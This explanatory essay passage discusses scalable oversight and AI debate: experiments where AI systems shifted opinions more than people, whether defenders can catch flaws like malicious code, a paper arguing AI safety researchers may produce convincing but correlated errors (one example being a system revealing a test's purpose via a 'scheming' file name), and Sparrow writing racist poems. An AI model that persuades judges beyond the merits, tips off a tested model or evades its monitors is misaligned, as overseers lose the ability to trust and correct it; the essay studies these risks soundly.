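In these experiments, the same ten policy positions gained 4.7 points when members of the public argued for them and about 13 when AI systems did, so how far people change their minds is a poor measure of how good a position is. The experiments don't show that AI systems can persuade people of falsehoods, because the positions had no agreed right answers. Nobody argued the other side, so the results provide little evidence about how well an opponent in a debate would protect Hugh. A limit on length would probably help to protect a judge, but the restricted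 AI was still as persuasive as world-class debaters with coaching.

### Relying on defenders instead of an ideal judge

Dai's question matters less if safety doesn't depend on HCH being good. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano said that Leike's approach didn't depend on this. He thought it relied instead on claims about the balance between offence and defence when teams of weak agents face strong ones. The supervisor in Leike's plan only needs to recognise a flaw, such as malicious code, when a capable AI system points it out, and doesn't need to know what an idealised Hugh would conclude.

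In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving used a political example to explain why a capable opponent might be enough. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote. He watched senators leave the chamber for a snack or the toilet, and called the vote when those who remained favoured his side. An equally skilled opponent could have explained the trick to everyone else, who might then have changed the rule.

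It isn't clear that defenders would have the advantage when the attack is a piece of software. A supervisor may be unable to run suspicious code safely, and Leike left open whether checking code would then still be easier than writing it. Dai also objected that the burden of proof in practice fell on sceptics, who had to produce convincing arguments against the laboratories' plans. He said the laboratories ought to have much stronger theoretical foundations before they went ahead.

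This approach also fails if neither the supervisor nor the assistant recognises the flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a more powerful one.

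Training on human approval makes such mistakes harder to find, because it discourages only the ones reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, a system might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

Shared errors are a problem here too. Suppose ten research papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. AI researchers that are copies of one model, trained on the same data, are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but here developers might release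 a dangerous model first.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate and amplification can solve this. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions helps only if people can judge those questions more easily than the whole, and experts will still disagree on some of them. Someone also has to combine the answers, which are probabilities with correlated errors, and no current method does this well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing people and AI assistants on collections of research in which another team has deliberately hidden errors.

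Developers may be relying on these methods anyway. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, has noted that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research. He also noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, a bias that could affect everyone who judges the results.

Irving told Reed that the leading AI companies all plan some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training tries to make a model behave well in general, so that it also does so when supervising other models. Monitoring is meant to catch the remaining bad behaviour. Irving thinks this combination could work but knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still less capable than people in important ways.

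His doubts come partly from working on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model, around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, which it did fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry and found that it would readily write racist poems.
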